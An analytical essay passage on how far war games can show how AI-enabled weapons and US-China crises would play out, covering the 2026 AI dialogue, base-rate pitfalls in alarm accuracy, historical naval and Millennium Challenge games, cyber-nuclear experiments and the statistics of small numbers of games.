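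People had suggested a channel before the agreement, some of them without using an exercise. Participants in the Thailand and China-Europe talks had seen the need for one in their scenarios. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren drew on existing contacts between the two countries, rather than a game, to recommend notification procedures and consultations after an incident. These contacts include talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Jiang's proposal for a military hotline appeared in September, when preparations for the summit were already under way. Officials could therefore have taken the idea from several sources, including Cold War history.

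Some officials had probably heard of the unofficial work. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of US-Chinese dialogues at think tanks and universities that was busy in the days before the summit. This activity makes it plausible that the ideas reached government, but it doesn't show whether an imagined crisis persuaded anyone.

The agreement also addresses different concerns from the war games. Their players worried about weapons that fire by mistake and officers who then have to explain what happened. The official dialogue grew out of trade consultations, and public descriptions of it concern advanced AI models more than drones or warships. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing models before release. He also said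 the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that lesson is too general to trace to one exercise, since it could have come from almost any of them. If the two navies adopted a specific proposal, such as the signal in Thomas Shugart's report for an uncrewed craft that has gone rogue, that would be better evidence of influence.

Each government also had its own reasons to agree. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), so it may have seen the talks partly as a way to support its own development. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders consider AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. She also points out that the agreement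 doesn't restrain either country's AI development and has no means of enforcement or verification. Because both governments already wanted an agreement and this one required little of them, they may have needed little persuasion to accept it.

It is less clear how far governments have followed through. The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At a Brookings event in October, experts hoped this meeting would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. He suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each side must disclose (China Daily, 2026, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*).

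On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from China's state news agency, reports a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, but no result from the AI dialogue. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

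By early December, there was no public report that the promised November exchange had taken place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over advanced AI chips still unresolved.

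## Why are games weak on technology that has not been used?

Designers of war games have had to work without a record of how AI-enabled systems fail, though one will slowly build up if American and Chinese officials start reporting AI incidents to each other. Before play begins, a designer has to decide how often a system recognises a target correctly, how fast it fires and what makes it go wrong, and put these decisions into the players' briefing or the adjudication rules. As with a scripted malfunction, the game can then show how people respond, but not whether the real system would behave that way.

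Small changes in a system's assumed performance can change what a sensible officer should do, so a rough description is not enough. Even a figure that sounds precise may leave out what the officer most needs to know.

### What "95 per cent accurate" leaves out

Suppose a navy's software classifies approaching vessels as hostile or harmless, and is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. If it examines 200 vessels in a day and two are hostile, it will raise an average of 1.9 true alarms and 9.9 false ones (5 per cent of the 198 harmless vessels). Only about 16 per cent of the alarms are real, but an officer who has heard "95 per cent accurate" might think that a vessel that sets off the alarm is almost certainly hostile.

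The share of real alarms depends on how many hostile vessels are present as well as on the software:

| Accuracy on both kinds | Hostile contacts out of 200 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 1.7 | 29.7 | 5% |
| 95% | 2 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| 99% | 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 50% |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Alarms from the same software are therefore far more trustworthy in a battle than in a standoff among fishing boats, where a mistake could start a battle. Some teams in Hoover's game about a misfire in the Taiwan Strait were told only that their system had assessed threats correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time. If two of 200 boats were hostile, between one in six and one in two of that system's alarms would be real.

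A designer can fix the briefing by giving separate error rates for hostile and harmless contacts and an estimate of how many of each to expect. But the numbers would still be invented, and real errors aren't spread evenly across contacts. If the software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat because of the shape of its mast, it will probably do the same with every boat of that type, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it. The designer can include such a failure in the game only if somebody has already thought of it.

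### Machine speed and secret settings

When a move lasts an hour, players have time to discuss a decision that real officers might have to make in seconds, or might never get to make. Organisers can tell the players that their uncrewed boats and the enemy's have just exchanged fire for eight seconds, and show them the damage. This conveys the shock of finding out too late, but because the organisers chose the damage themselves, it is not evidence of what would happen in a real exchange.

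Predicting how two rival AI systems would react to each other is harder still. Suppose that each navy's software answers the other's last step, such as moving boats forward, with a step of its own. If every reply is 10 per cent smaller than the step it answers, the twentieth reply will be only 12 per cent as large as the original step. If every reply is 10 per cent larger, the twentieth will be almost seven times as large. At one reply a second, the two cases would look similar at first but reach these very different results within 20 seconds. Players can't work out by discussion which case they are in, because it depends on the settings of both systems.

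A government will not willingly disclose those settings to a rival, and may hide them from most of its own officers. Designers often respond by inventing countries and equipment. Lin-Greenberg (2022) used two fictional states in *Wargame of Drones* so that military personnel could take part without worrying about revealing classified information, but players then had to guess how closely the invented enemy resembled a real one.

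Even familiar equipment can make a scenario seem dated. Lin-Greenberg's games featured the loss of an MQ-1 Predator, and one player joked that the enemy was "helping us out" by speeding up the retirement of older drones. His team might have reacted differently to losing the newest model. AI scenarios can become outdated even faster, as RAND's Robot Insurgency did.

### The naval games before the Pacific war

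Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war with Japan while naval aviation was still new. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told students there in 1960 that those earlier officers had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Advocates of using war games to study AI often appeal to this history. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) uses it to argue for a new Pentagon centre for crisis simulation. It also warns that AI will shrink the time available for decisions to milliseconds. That speed is the hardest thing to reproduce in a game played by people.

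A Hoover Institution essay describes Nimitz's remark as part of a myth. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover webinar on the surviving records, Jon Scott Logel of the Naval War College says the college corresponded with the retired Nimitz in 1962 to arrive at the wording people now quote. The records also show how much the games depended on their designers' assumptions. The 1923 rules run to 110 pages and cover gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft.

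Norman Friedman, a naval historian who photographed most of the surviving games, gives an example of how such rules could mislead. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used its gaming data to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of fleets, was a bad deal for the United States. But he had overstated the power of British guns, and the American fleet did better once someone corrected the figures.

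More often, the designers lacked information. According to Friedman, they did not know about Japan's torpedoes, the thickness of enemy deck armour or how well the fuses in shells worked. Their damage rules also left out lucky hits, so the British battlecruiser *Hood* could not have blown up in a game as it did in 1941. The designers also did not foresee kamikaze attacks, an exception that Nimitz also made. Apart from the kamikaze attacks, these are all facts about how equipment performs, which players could not have learned from the game however well they played.

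The games were much better at showing the consequences of facts the navy already knew. Until 1933, the American plan was to steam directly across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In that year's big game the Americans won the battle as usual, but most of their battleships were damaged below the waterline. The officer who evaluated the game pointed out that these ships would sink at anchor in the southern Philippines, because there were no dry docks there, while the Japanese could go home for repairs. The head of the navy read his account and changed the plan to a step-by-step advance, which is how the United States later fought the war.

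That conclusion would have held for a wide range of estimates of a Japanese torpedo's power, and a stronger torpedo would only have made it more convincing. A useful test for games about AI is whether their findings also hold across a range of assumptions about the technology. When the players in Thailand concluded that nobody would believe a government's claim of accident, their reasoning applied whether the weapon was 95 or 99 per cent accurate. A finding that a fleet should switch on automatic fire would depend on that figure.

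Aircraft carriers are the closest parallel to AI, since they were new and changed how navies fought. The games suggested that carriers were very vulnerable and should operate apart from the battleships. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the US Navy's transformation, though its influence declined after 1933. But the navy already had aircraft and held full-scale exercises at sea in the same years, which gave officers a chance to notice when the games' rules were wrong. Logel thinks that Ernest King, who commanded the navy in the Second World War, formed his views on carriers from both the games and the exercises.

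The Hoover essay attributes the games' influence mainly to the officers they taught. For many, a game was the first occasion to think hard about aircraft or submarines, and several later commanded the Pacific war. A game can have this benefit even if its torpedo data are wrong. Friedman wants today's officers to encounter AI and cyber weapons through games too, using synthetic versions where the real details are secret. The officers would learn to ask better questions about these weapons, but the games would give them no evidence of how well the weapons work.

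### Millennium Challenge 2002

The Pentagon's notorious Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise had the opposite fault, because the organisers overruled the players to protect the concept they were testing. That concept, "Rapid Decisive Operations", was that American forces with superior information could win quickly. The exercise was set in 2007 and cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, some in live manoeuvres and others in computer simulations.

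Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, Red. The American side, Blue, issued an ultimatum, rebuffed his attempts to negotiate and moved more ships into the Gulf. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming anyway and struck first. Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

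Van Riper described what happened next in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships. They had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. A flaw in the simulation had helped Red by preventing Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one cruiser.

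Restarting the exercise was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting for their part and would have learned little if it had ended on the first day. The problem was using the restarted exercise to judge the concept. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave Red's forces instructions directly. Controllers arranged to switch off air defences near the route of an airborne landing and later scripted the surrender of Red troops on two islands. Van Riper wrote that Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy "who could win".

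Blue's equipment was also partly imaginary. It fired 117 of one type of ballistic missile interceptor, but only 50 were due to exist by 2008, so Blue used 67 more than it could have had even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned that nobody should draw conclusions from the success of Blue's missile defence. He had an obvious stake in the argument and called his assessments subjective, but this objection rests on the number of interceptors.

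Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* shows how easily an assumption about a new weapon can reappear as a result. A general reported that, in a linked air force experiment, the stealth of the F/A-22 fighter and the B-2 bomber had enabled a task force to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. The F/A-22 had not yet entered service, so its success in the experiment depended heavily on how well the planners expected it to hide from radar.

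Van Riper's own choices are better evidence, because no rule required them. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. The controllers had assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue destroyed its main network. A designer testing AI-enabled surveillance can make the same mistake by specifying how many messages it intercepts and forgetting that the enemy may stop sending them.

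Secrecy removed another of Red's options. The director had already refused Van Riper's request to use nerve gas, saying that it did not fit the character Van Riper was playing. When another Red officer asked again, the controllers replied that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. So Blue never faced an attack that Red's commander considered central to his strategy.

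### Giving different players different technology

The best response to these problems is to run an experimental war game in which the technology differs from group to group, as the system's accuracy did in Hoover's game. The designer then doesn't have to settle on one guess about how the technology performs. If the groups make the same decisions, the uncertainty about the technology matters less. If their decisions differ, the designer has learned which technical fact governments most need to establish.

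*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to study whether cyber weaknesses in nuclear command would tempt a government to use nuclear weapons early. Many scholars had feared that a country which might lose the ability to launch its weapons would fire them first.

Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, which had a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, Other State. In the first crisis, Other State took control of a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, it invaded Our State and considered using nuclear weapons. The researchers gave some teams, chosen at random, an "exploit", a cyber tool that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also told some teams, again chosen at random, that Other State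 had such a tool against them, which the researchers called a "vulnerability". Some teams had both and some had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used them, and the chance that all nine would be in the half with an exploit by luck alone is less than 1 in 500. Teams often combined the exploit with air strikes or special forces raids on Other State's nuclear weapons, apparently because the exploit seemed to offer a brief opportunity.

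Many players said that vulnerability, by contrast, made them more cautious about nuclear weapons because they weren't sure their own would work. But many teams also feared losing control of their weapons, and tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automating the launch.

The researchers deliberately described an extremely powerful cyber tool, which they acknowledge would be unlikely in reality unless a state had a highly centralised command network with few backups. They reasoned that if even this tool had no effect, weaker ones would probably have none either. That reasoning works well for the vulnerability, because players didn't rush to use nuclear weapons when told that an enemy could probably disable their entire arsenal, so a smaller weakness seems unlikely to make them do so. It doesn't apply to the exploit, which did have an effect.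 A less powerful tool might have emboldened fewer teams, or none.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit was the greater danger. But the teams given the exploit had been told it was very likely to work, so those who relied on it were partly just believing their briefing. The teams without the exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of them planned a cyberattack on nuclear command, although nothing in their briefing said they could carry one out. Players evidently had confidence in cyber weapons before the game began.

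Whether that belief is mistaken depends on how real networks are built. The game had no opponent or adjudication, so no team found out whether its attack had worked, and the design had to rely on an assumption about what a cyberattack on a command network can do. In a later paper, Schneider (2026) argues that this depends on the network's structure, which earlier research has overlooked. A highly centralised network may encourage a deliberate attack, while a complex one that mixes nuclear and other functions makes inadvertent or accidental escalation more likely.

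### Not going to war over a Predator

Lin-Greenberg's games were much smaller, but the feature he varied needed no guesswork. He gave seven teams (28 participants) 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a similar aircraft whose crew of four died.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed a strike whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The discussions fit this result. Players who had lost a drone joked and agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", while an army colonel who had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off". The drone teams still worried about looking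 weak, and suggested escorts, diplomatic protests or a show of force.

In these games, losing a crewed aircraft always meant four deaths, so the games can't show whether players responded to the deaths or to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits a similar pattern. It took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October, but a month later it responded to the loss of a jet by striking Turkish-backed rebels.

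Drones may still not make war less likely overall. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that they also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, because they put fewer of their own people at risk. In an invented example, if drones halve the chance that a shootdown leads to fighting but make shootdowns three times as common, fighting becomes 50 per cent more frequent. The games began after the shootdown, so they could measure only how likely it was to lead to fighting.

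Lin-Greenberg's games also provide little evidence about autonomous weapons. A person flies a Predator by remote control, and armed forces had used it for years, so nobody had to guess whether there was a pilot on board. To study the loss of an autonomous aircraft that had strayed across a border, the designer would have to decide how it navigates, why it strayed and whether the enemy could tell. The experiment would then need many of the assumptions that Lin-Greenberg avoided.

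### What varying the technology leaves unsolved

The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and others to fund more experimental war games about AI and nuclear decisions. These would be valuable because an experiment can cover several imagined machines, while a single game covers only one. For example, if players behave the same way whether 5 or 50 per cent of a machine's alarms are real, better software alone may not make a crisis safer.

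But an experiment covers only the versions that its designers think of, and few teams are available to play them. Suppose a designer varies a weapon's accuracy, speed, visibility to the enemy and reliability, with three settings for each. That makes 81 combinations, and testing each combination with 20 teams would require 1,620 teams. Schneider and colleagues took two years to run 115 teams, so at their pace the experiment would take about 28 years. A designer can test fewer combinations, but has to decide beforehand which ones don't matter.

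Games have less evidence to draw on for AI than for nuclear weapons, though people sometimes describe the two as equally lacking in evidence. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, which reports an experimental war game about nuclear weapons designed to produce particular effects, quotes the British strategist Michael Quinlan's remark that we have "no empirical data beyond 1945" on how events would run after nuclear use. That is true of the human response, but governments have exploded many nuclear weapons in tests, so a game designer has a fairly good idea of what a given bomb would do to an airfield. If the game involves an untried AI system, the designer is unsure both how the system would perform and how people would respond.

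Technical trials can reduce the uncertainty about the weapon. A navy could run its software in crowded waters, record the alarms, including false ones, and pass them on to players in a later game. The players would have to decide whether to believe each alarm, as a real crew would, and the game's designers would not have to invent an error rate. The navy could not test the rival's software this way, though that software would also make mistakes about the same boats.

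## How much can a few games with stand-in players prove?

Even if a game used alarms from real software, a stand-in would still be playing the president, and her decisions couldn't start a real war. Whether her choices resemble a president's is a question of external validity, which technical testing can't answer.

### Substitutes for leaders

Organisers often can't get even the officials they invite. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a typical Pentagon game in which the invited four-star generals and undersecretaries have other meetings and send substitutes. ARI is campaigning for a new Pentagon centre, so it has a reason to stress the failings of the present system.

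People with real power sometimes play in these games. In July 2026, members of Congress took part in a CSIS exercise about AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a conflict over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). But in a real attack, the president would make the most urgent decisions.

*Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a Cold War exercise, Ivy League '82, in which organisers simulated a Soviet nuclear attack once with a stand-in president and once with Ronald Reagan. The plans required the president to board a flying command post, but Reagan refused because he wanted to manage the crisis from the White House. One refusal is weak evidence about presidents in general, but the planners needed to know what this president would do, and they could not have learned that from a stand-in.

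During a war game, even Reagan knew that no missiles were coming. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the Cuban missile crisis brought out unexpected strengths in some of his brother's advisers and overwhelmed others. Real danger could therefore make leaders more or less cautious than players, so we can't correct for its absence by adjusting every result in the same direction.

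Games also give players a strong bias toward action, according to League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). People who have set aside a day to play and have a list of possible moves are unlikely to choose none, whereas a real president can often wait.

Some players resist this pressure. Sullivan describes a recent game in which a senior political appointee played America's leaders. The military players wanted to strike enemy targets quickly and were surprised when he withheld permission while he thought. He told them afterwards that they had asked him for the most consequential decision any president would ever have to make. A retired general in the same role might have approved the strike at once, so the result probably depended on whom the organisers invited.

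War game organisers tend to invite people from their own world. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* says that most games stay within the defence community, and that women and people of colour sometimes struggle to be heard among defence leaders. *Human vs. Machine* acknowledges that its 214 players under-represented some groups and leaned towards an American perspective.

### Each side plays the other

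Americans usually play the Chinese side in American games. Over five years, Sullivan took part in 12 games for the US armed forces and commanded the enemy in nine of them, supported by experts from the intelligence agencies. Such a player may know a great deal about a rival's weapons and doctrine, but all nine games depended on one American's idea of how the enemy thinks.

He has also had more practice than his opponents. Sullivan explains that enemy players fight the same imagined wars repeatedly, while many officers on the American side are trying out their war plans for the first time. General John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after another game that the enemy team "just ran rings around us". An American defeat may partly reflect the enemy players' greater experience with these games. China's real commanders, whose country last fought a war in 1979,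 might not have that advantage.

Political decisions are even harder to imitate than military ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. If they can't easily do that, we should be cautious about how they portray Xi Jinping deciding whether an American misfire was an accident.

The Chinese armed forces have the same problem in reverse. They call the enemy "Blue", the colour Americans use for themselves. *The PLA Navy's Blue Team Center Games for War* (Martinson, 2024) describes a centre at the Naval Command College in Nanjing whose experts study China's likely enemies and play them in war games, sometimes in enemy uniform. The college also holds a seven- to ten-day game called Sea Plan every winter.

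*The wargaming signalling paradox* (Ruzic, 2026), citing Martinson, reports that the centre criticised its own work in 2017. Its experts had viewed the enemy from a Chinese perspective and given it Chinese command systems and methods. Some games had turned into "Red vs. Red confrontations", in which China in effect fought itself. Martinson noted that other countries have these problems too, and that it was unclear how far the centre had fixed them.

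Most of what outsiders know about Chinese exercises concerns how they are organised. *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that the Chinese armed forces appear to prefer computerised games and have experimented with political warfare in them. They have also held contests for AI players since 2017. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a paper from the US Army's T2COM, describes growing use of units dedicated to playing the enemy in field training. These activities are mainly about how to fight rather than how to stop an unwanted war.

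Ruzic also examines a 2025 simulation from the Beijing Institute of Technology, in which 27 drones had a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying a Taiwan-style defence. No people played, and the simulated defenders followed fixed rules, never adapted and got no help from allies. A drone that entered a jamming zone always had a 20 per cent chance of being lost. Thousands of runs made the result precise, but it applies only to defenders who behave like that. Ruzic, who works for the arms company BAE Systems, sees the study as a sign that Chinese planning is overconfident, but one conference paper is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

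Chinese essays on AI and escalation are publicly available, but hardly any Chinese games are. A review in Lawfare found that scholars linked to the Chinese military wrote in almost every paper it covered on the subject that they expected AI to make escalation harder to control. Many Americans share that worry, but it doesn't show what Chinese officers would do in a crisis. There seems to be no public Chinese counterpart to Hoover's misfire game. A game in which Chinese officers decided how to respond after an American AI system killed Chinese fishermen would fill the largest gap in the American evidence.

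### What 15 peaceful games can show

Suppose that 15 groups play through the same AI accident and none of them goes to war. If the games are independent and each has a probability *p* of ending in war, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Even if *p* were about 18 per cent, or nearly one game in five, that chance would still be about 5 per cent.

Statisticians call 18 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of games gives a quick estimate of it, which is 20 per cent here. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, the organisers would need 299 games without a war.

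A single game with dramatic escalation proves just as little. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, held a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan in 2030. It reported "strong directional evidence" that such a war would create compelling pressures to use nuclear weapons in the region. But an outcome that occurs in only 5 per cent of games could still occur in the one game that is played. The organisers had also designed the scenario to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise could not show how often a war would reach that point. Heritage concluded that America's initial reluctance to escalate had been counterproductive, but it had no second game in which the Americans escalated sooner to compare with the first.

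Selective reporting adds to the problem. If ten institutions each run one game, and each game has a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one ends that way is about 65 per cent. That game will probably get the headlines. A reader who hears only about that game will think the danger is much greater than all ten results would support.

Large numbers of players can also mislead, because teammates listen to one another. Statisticians measure how alike their answers are with a correlation, ρ. At zero, one player's answer tells you nothing about her teammates' answers, and at one, everyone in a team gives the same answer. For teams of *m* people, dividing the number of players by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, called the design effect, gives the number of independent players who would provide as much information. For 200 players in 40 teams of five, the results are:

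| Correlation within teams | Design effect | 200 players count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 67 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 |

The last row applies when each team submits one joint decision, as in Hoover's game, where 214 experts made 48 decisions. CSIS's study of a rival's unknown AI had 29 players. If they sat in four rooms of about seven, a correlation of 0.5 within each room would mean they provided about as much information as seven independent players.

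Games can also fail to be independent of one another, for instance when the same facilitator runs all of them or the same person always commands the enemy. Running more games doesn't correct an error they all share. If real leaders are half as likely to fire as the people who play them, a thousand games will give a very precise estimate of how likely leaders are to fire, but it will be twice as high as it should be.

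### Nuclear restraint in the archives

Some Cold War games had players much closer to real power. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war and discussed their decisions at length. Pauly found that they held back from nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

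Ludvik (2019) reports in *Article Review 120* that the study covered 26 games held between 1958 and 1972. Fear of retaliation came up in 12 of them, doubts about the weapons' usefulness in nine, reputation in eight and ethical objections in only three. This counts against the idea that a moral taboo restrained American officials, though people may leave their strongest moral assumptions unspoken.

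The most persuasive case is a game called DETEX. Its designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and risk-free as they could, but the American players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks. This restraint went against the organisers' framing, as did a refusal to use automatic fire in Hoover's game.

Restraint in some of the other games is less surprising. The study's appendix describes POLEX I, probably the Endicott House game of 1958, only as a "Poland crisis". Ludvik points out that NATO stood by when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, so nobody would have expected a nuclear attack over a similar crisis in Poland. He also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable.

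Some evidence suggests that these games felt like real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His comment suggests that officials argued in similar ways in both settings, but not that they would have made the same decisions. Real leaders have also refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, which fits the archival games, but this is a weak test because any group of players who always refrained would have passed it, whatever their reasons.

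Other scenarios do end in nuclear use. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) asks why this happens in scenarios and not in practice, and argues that designers should include the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold that arose in real crises and wars involving nuclear states. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) objects that designers often add a sudden crisis to today's relations between Washington and Beijing, which are full of reasons to stay at peace. Heath would model the politics on great powers that did go to war, after years of growing hostility and with many allies on each side.

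These two remedies could produce very different games. The great-power wars that Heath has in mind mostly happened before nuclear weapons existed, while the crises between nuclear states ended without nuclear use. A designer who relies on the wars is likely to get more escalation than one who relies on the crises. A better approach would be to run the game with each background and see whether the players' decisions change.

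The choice of players matters too. Ludvik reports that Pauly's officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, and concludes that researchers should not assume that surveys of the public reflect how decision-makers think. Still, Reddie (2024) lists the difference between elite and ordinary players as an open question. Expertise doesn't guarantee caution, since the mathematicians' players at RAND used nuclear weapons several times. Experience of war may also matter. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* notes that many people at RAND in the 1950s had fled or lived through the Second World War, which few of today's players can remember.

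### Should a war game be an experiment?

*Next-generation wargames* (2018), by Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues, proposed using digital games to collect large datasets from human players, which other researchers could reproduce and analyse statistically. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023), Goldblum and Reddie accept ordinary games as a way to teach people or explore a problem, but object to using them to answer questions about cause and effect.

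Goldblum and Reddie argue that researchers also need games without the algorithm to learn whether its advice makes nuclear escalation more likely. But organisers usually play a game only once, or change several things before playing it again. They also distrust the control team that decides what the players' moves lead to, because in the worst case it can steer the game towards a result the sponsor wants.

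In a game called SIGNAL, researchers can change the weapons that each player has. Its results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely and that players use them in place of larger ones.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, also want scholars to use games, but put more weight on realism. As Tecott (2022) summarises their case in *Article Review 157*, games immerse people more deeply than surveys do and often use players who resemble real decision-makers. The players also have to deal with one another and with the results of their own choices. All this should make their behaviour more realistic. Tecott objects that games may not be realistic enough when the imagined stakes are millions of lives, even if they are more realistic than surveys.

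Many practitioners think experimental control destroys what games do best. Sullivan quotes one of them, Ed McGrady, who says games are "about understanding, not knowledge" and help defence professionals escape the stories they locked themselves into. Players learn from each game, as Perla noted, and a live opponent makes every game different. If researchers script the enemy so that 100 teams face the same crisis, they lose the opponent who might do something no one had thought of. If they give the teams a fixed list of responses, nobody can invent a new one, as Van Riper did when he sent his orders by courier.

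The practitioners are right about what is lost, but a single free game still isn't evidence about causes. A sensible approach is to use free games to discover a possible path to war, then run an experiment to see what makes players more likely to take it. Goldblum and Reddie accept that exploratory games can raise questions for further research, and admit that their own requirements limited their creativity. The remaining dispute is largely about what people can claim from a game played once.

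Tecott thinks Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors are too modest in telling designers to aim for "realism, not prediction". If repeated games show that some factor makes players escalate, researchers should adjust their expectations about real crises at least a little. Tecott's argument is close to Dupuy's old complaint to Perla.

Researchers cannot recruit thousands of former defence ministers, so large experiments need less senior players. Students are easier to find but may be more willing to use force. Their games can still be useful for comparing decisions made with and without an AI adviser, even if they are a poor guide to how often leaders would attack. Suppose the adviser raises the share of student teams that attack from 40 to 60 per cent, while the true figures for leaders are 4 and 6 per cent. The student games would greatly overstate how often leaders attack, but would correctly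 show that the adviser makes an attack more likely. Even the comparison fails if leaders respond to the adviser differently from students, perhaps because leaders have staff who check its claims.

Few games have met the experimenters' standard so far. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate tests of statistical significance, allowance for error or control games. They hope AI players can make it possible to run more games, but whether such players behave like people is a separate question.

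### Learning the wrong lesson

ARI warns of "negative learning", in which participants take mistaken rules of thumb away from an imperfect exercise. An officer who loses an aircraft carrier in a game may remember the loss for years and forget that it depended on an umpire's guess. In Hoover's game the AI system misfires every time, so a player could easily conclude that such systems usually do.

Tecott observes that adjudicators short of time sometimes make rough guesses, and that those who are teaching may tilt a battle to make a point, such as how easily conventional fighting could turn nuclear. This may be good teaching, but a scholar who later finds the game in an archive could mistake the tilted result for evidence.

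The danger may be greater for armed forces that have little recent experience of war to check their games against. Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* asks whether the Chinese military might overestimate how far the lessons of its AI war games apply to real combat.

Sullivan argues that playing war games often protects commanders from surprise. He cites Douglas MacArthur, who in 1941 abandoned a plan for defending the Philippines that many games had supported. MacArthur tried instead to stop the Japanese on the beaches, and his forces were out of position when the Japanese landed. The games' lesson was sound in that case. A commander can't know beforehand whether a lesson is sound, but he can at least examine how the game produced it.

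### What a report should disclose

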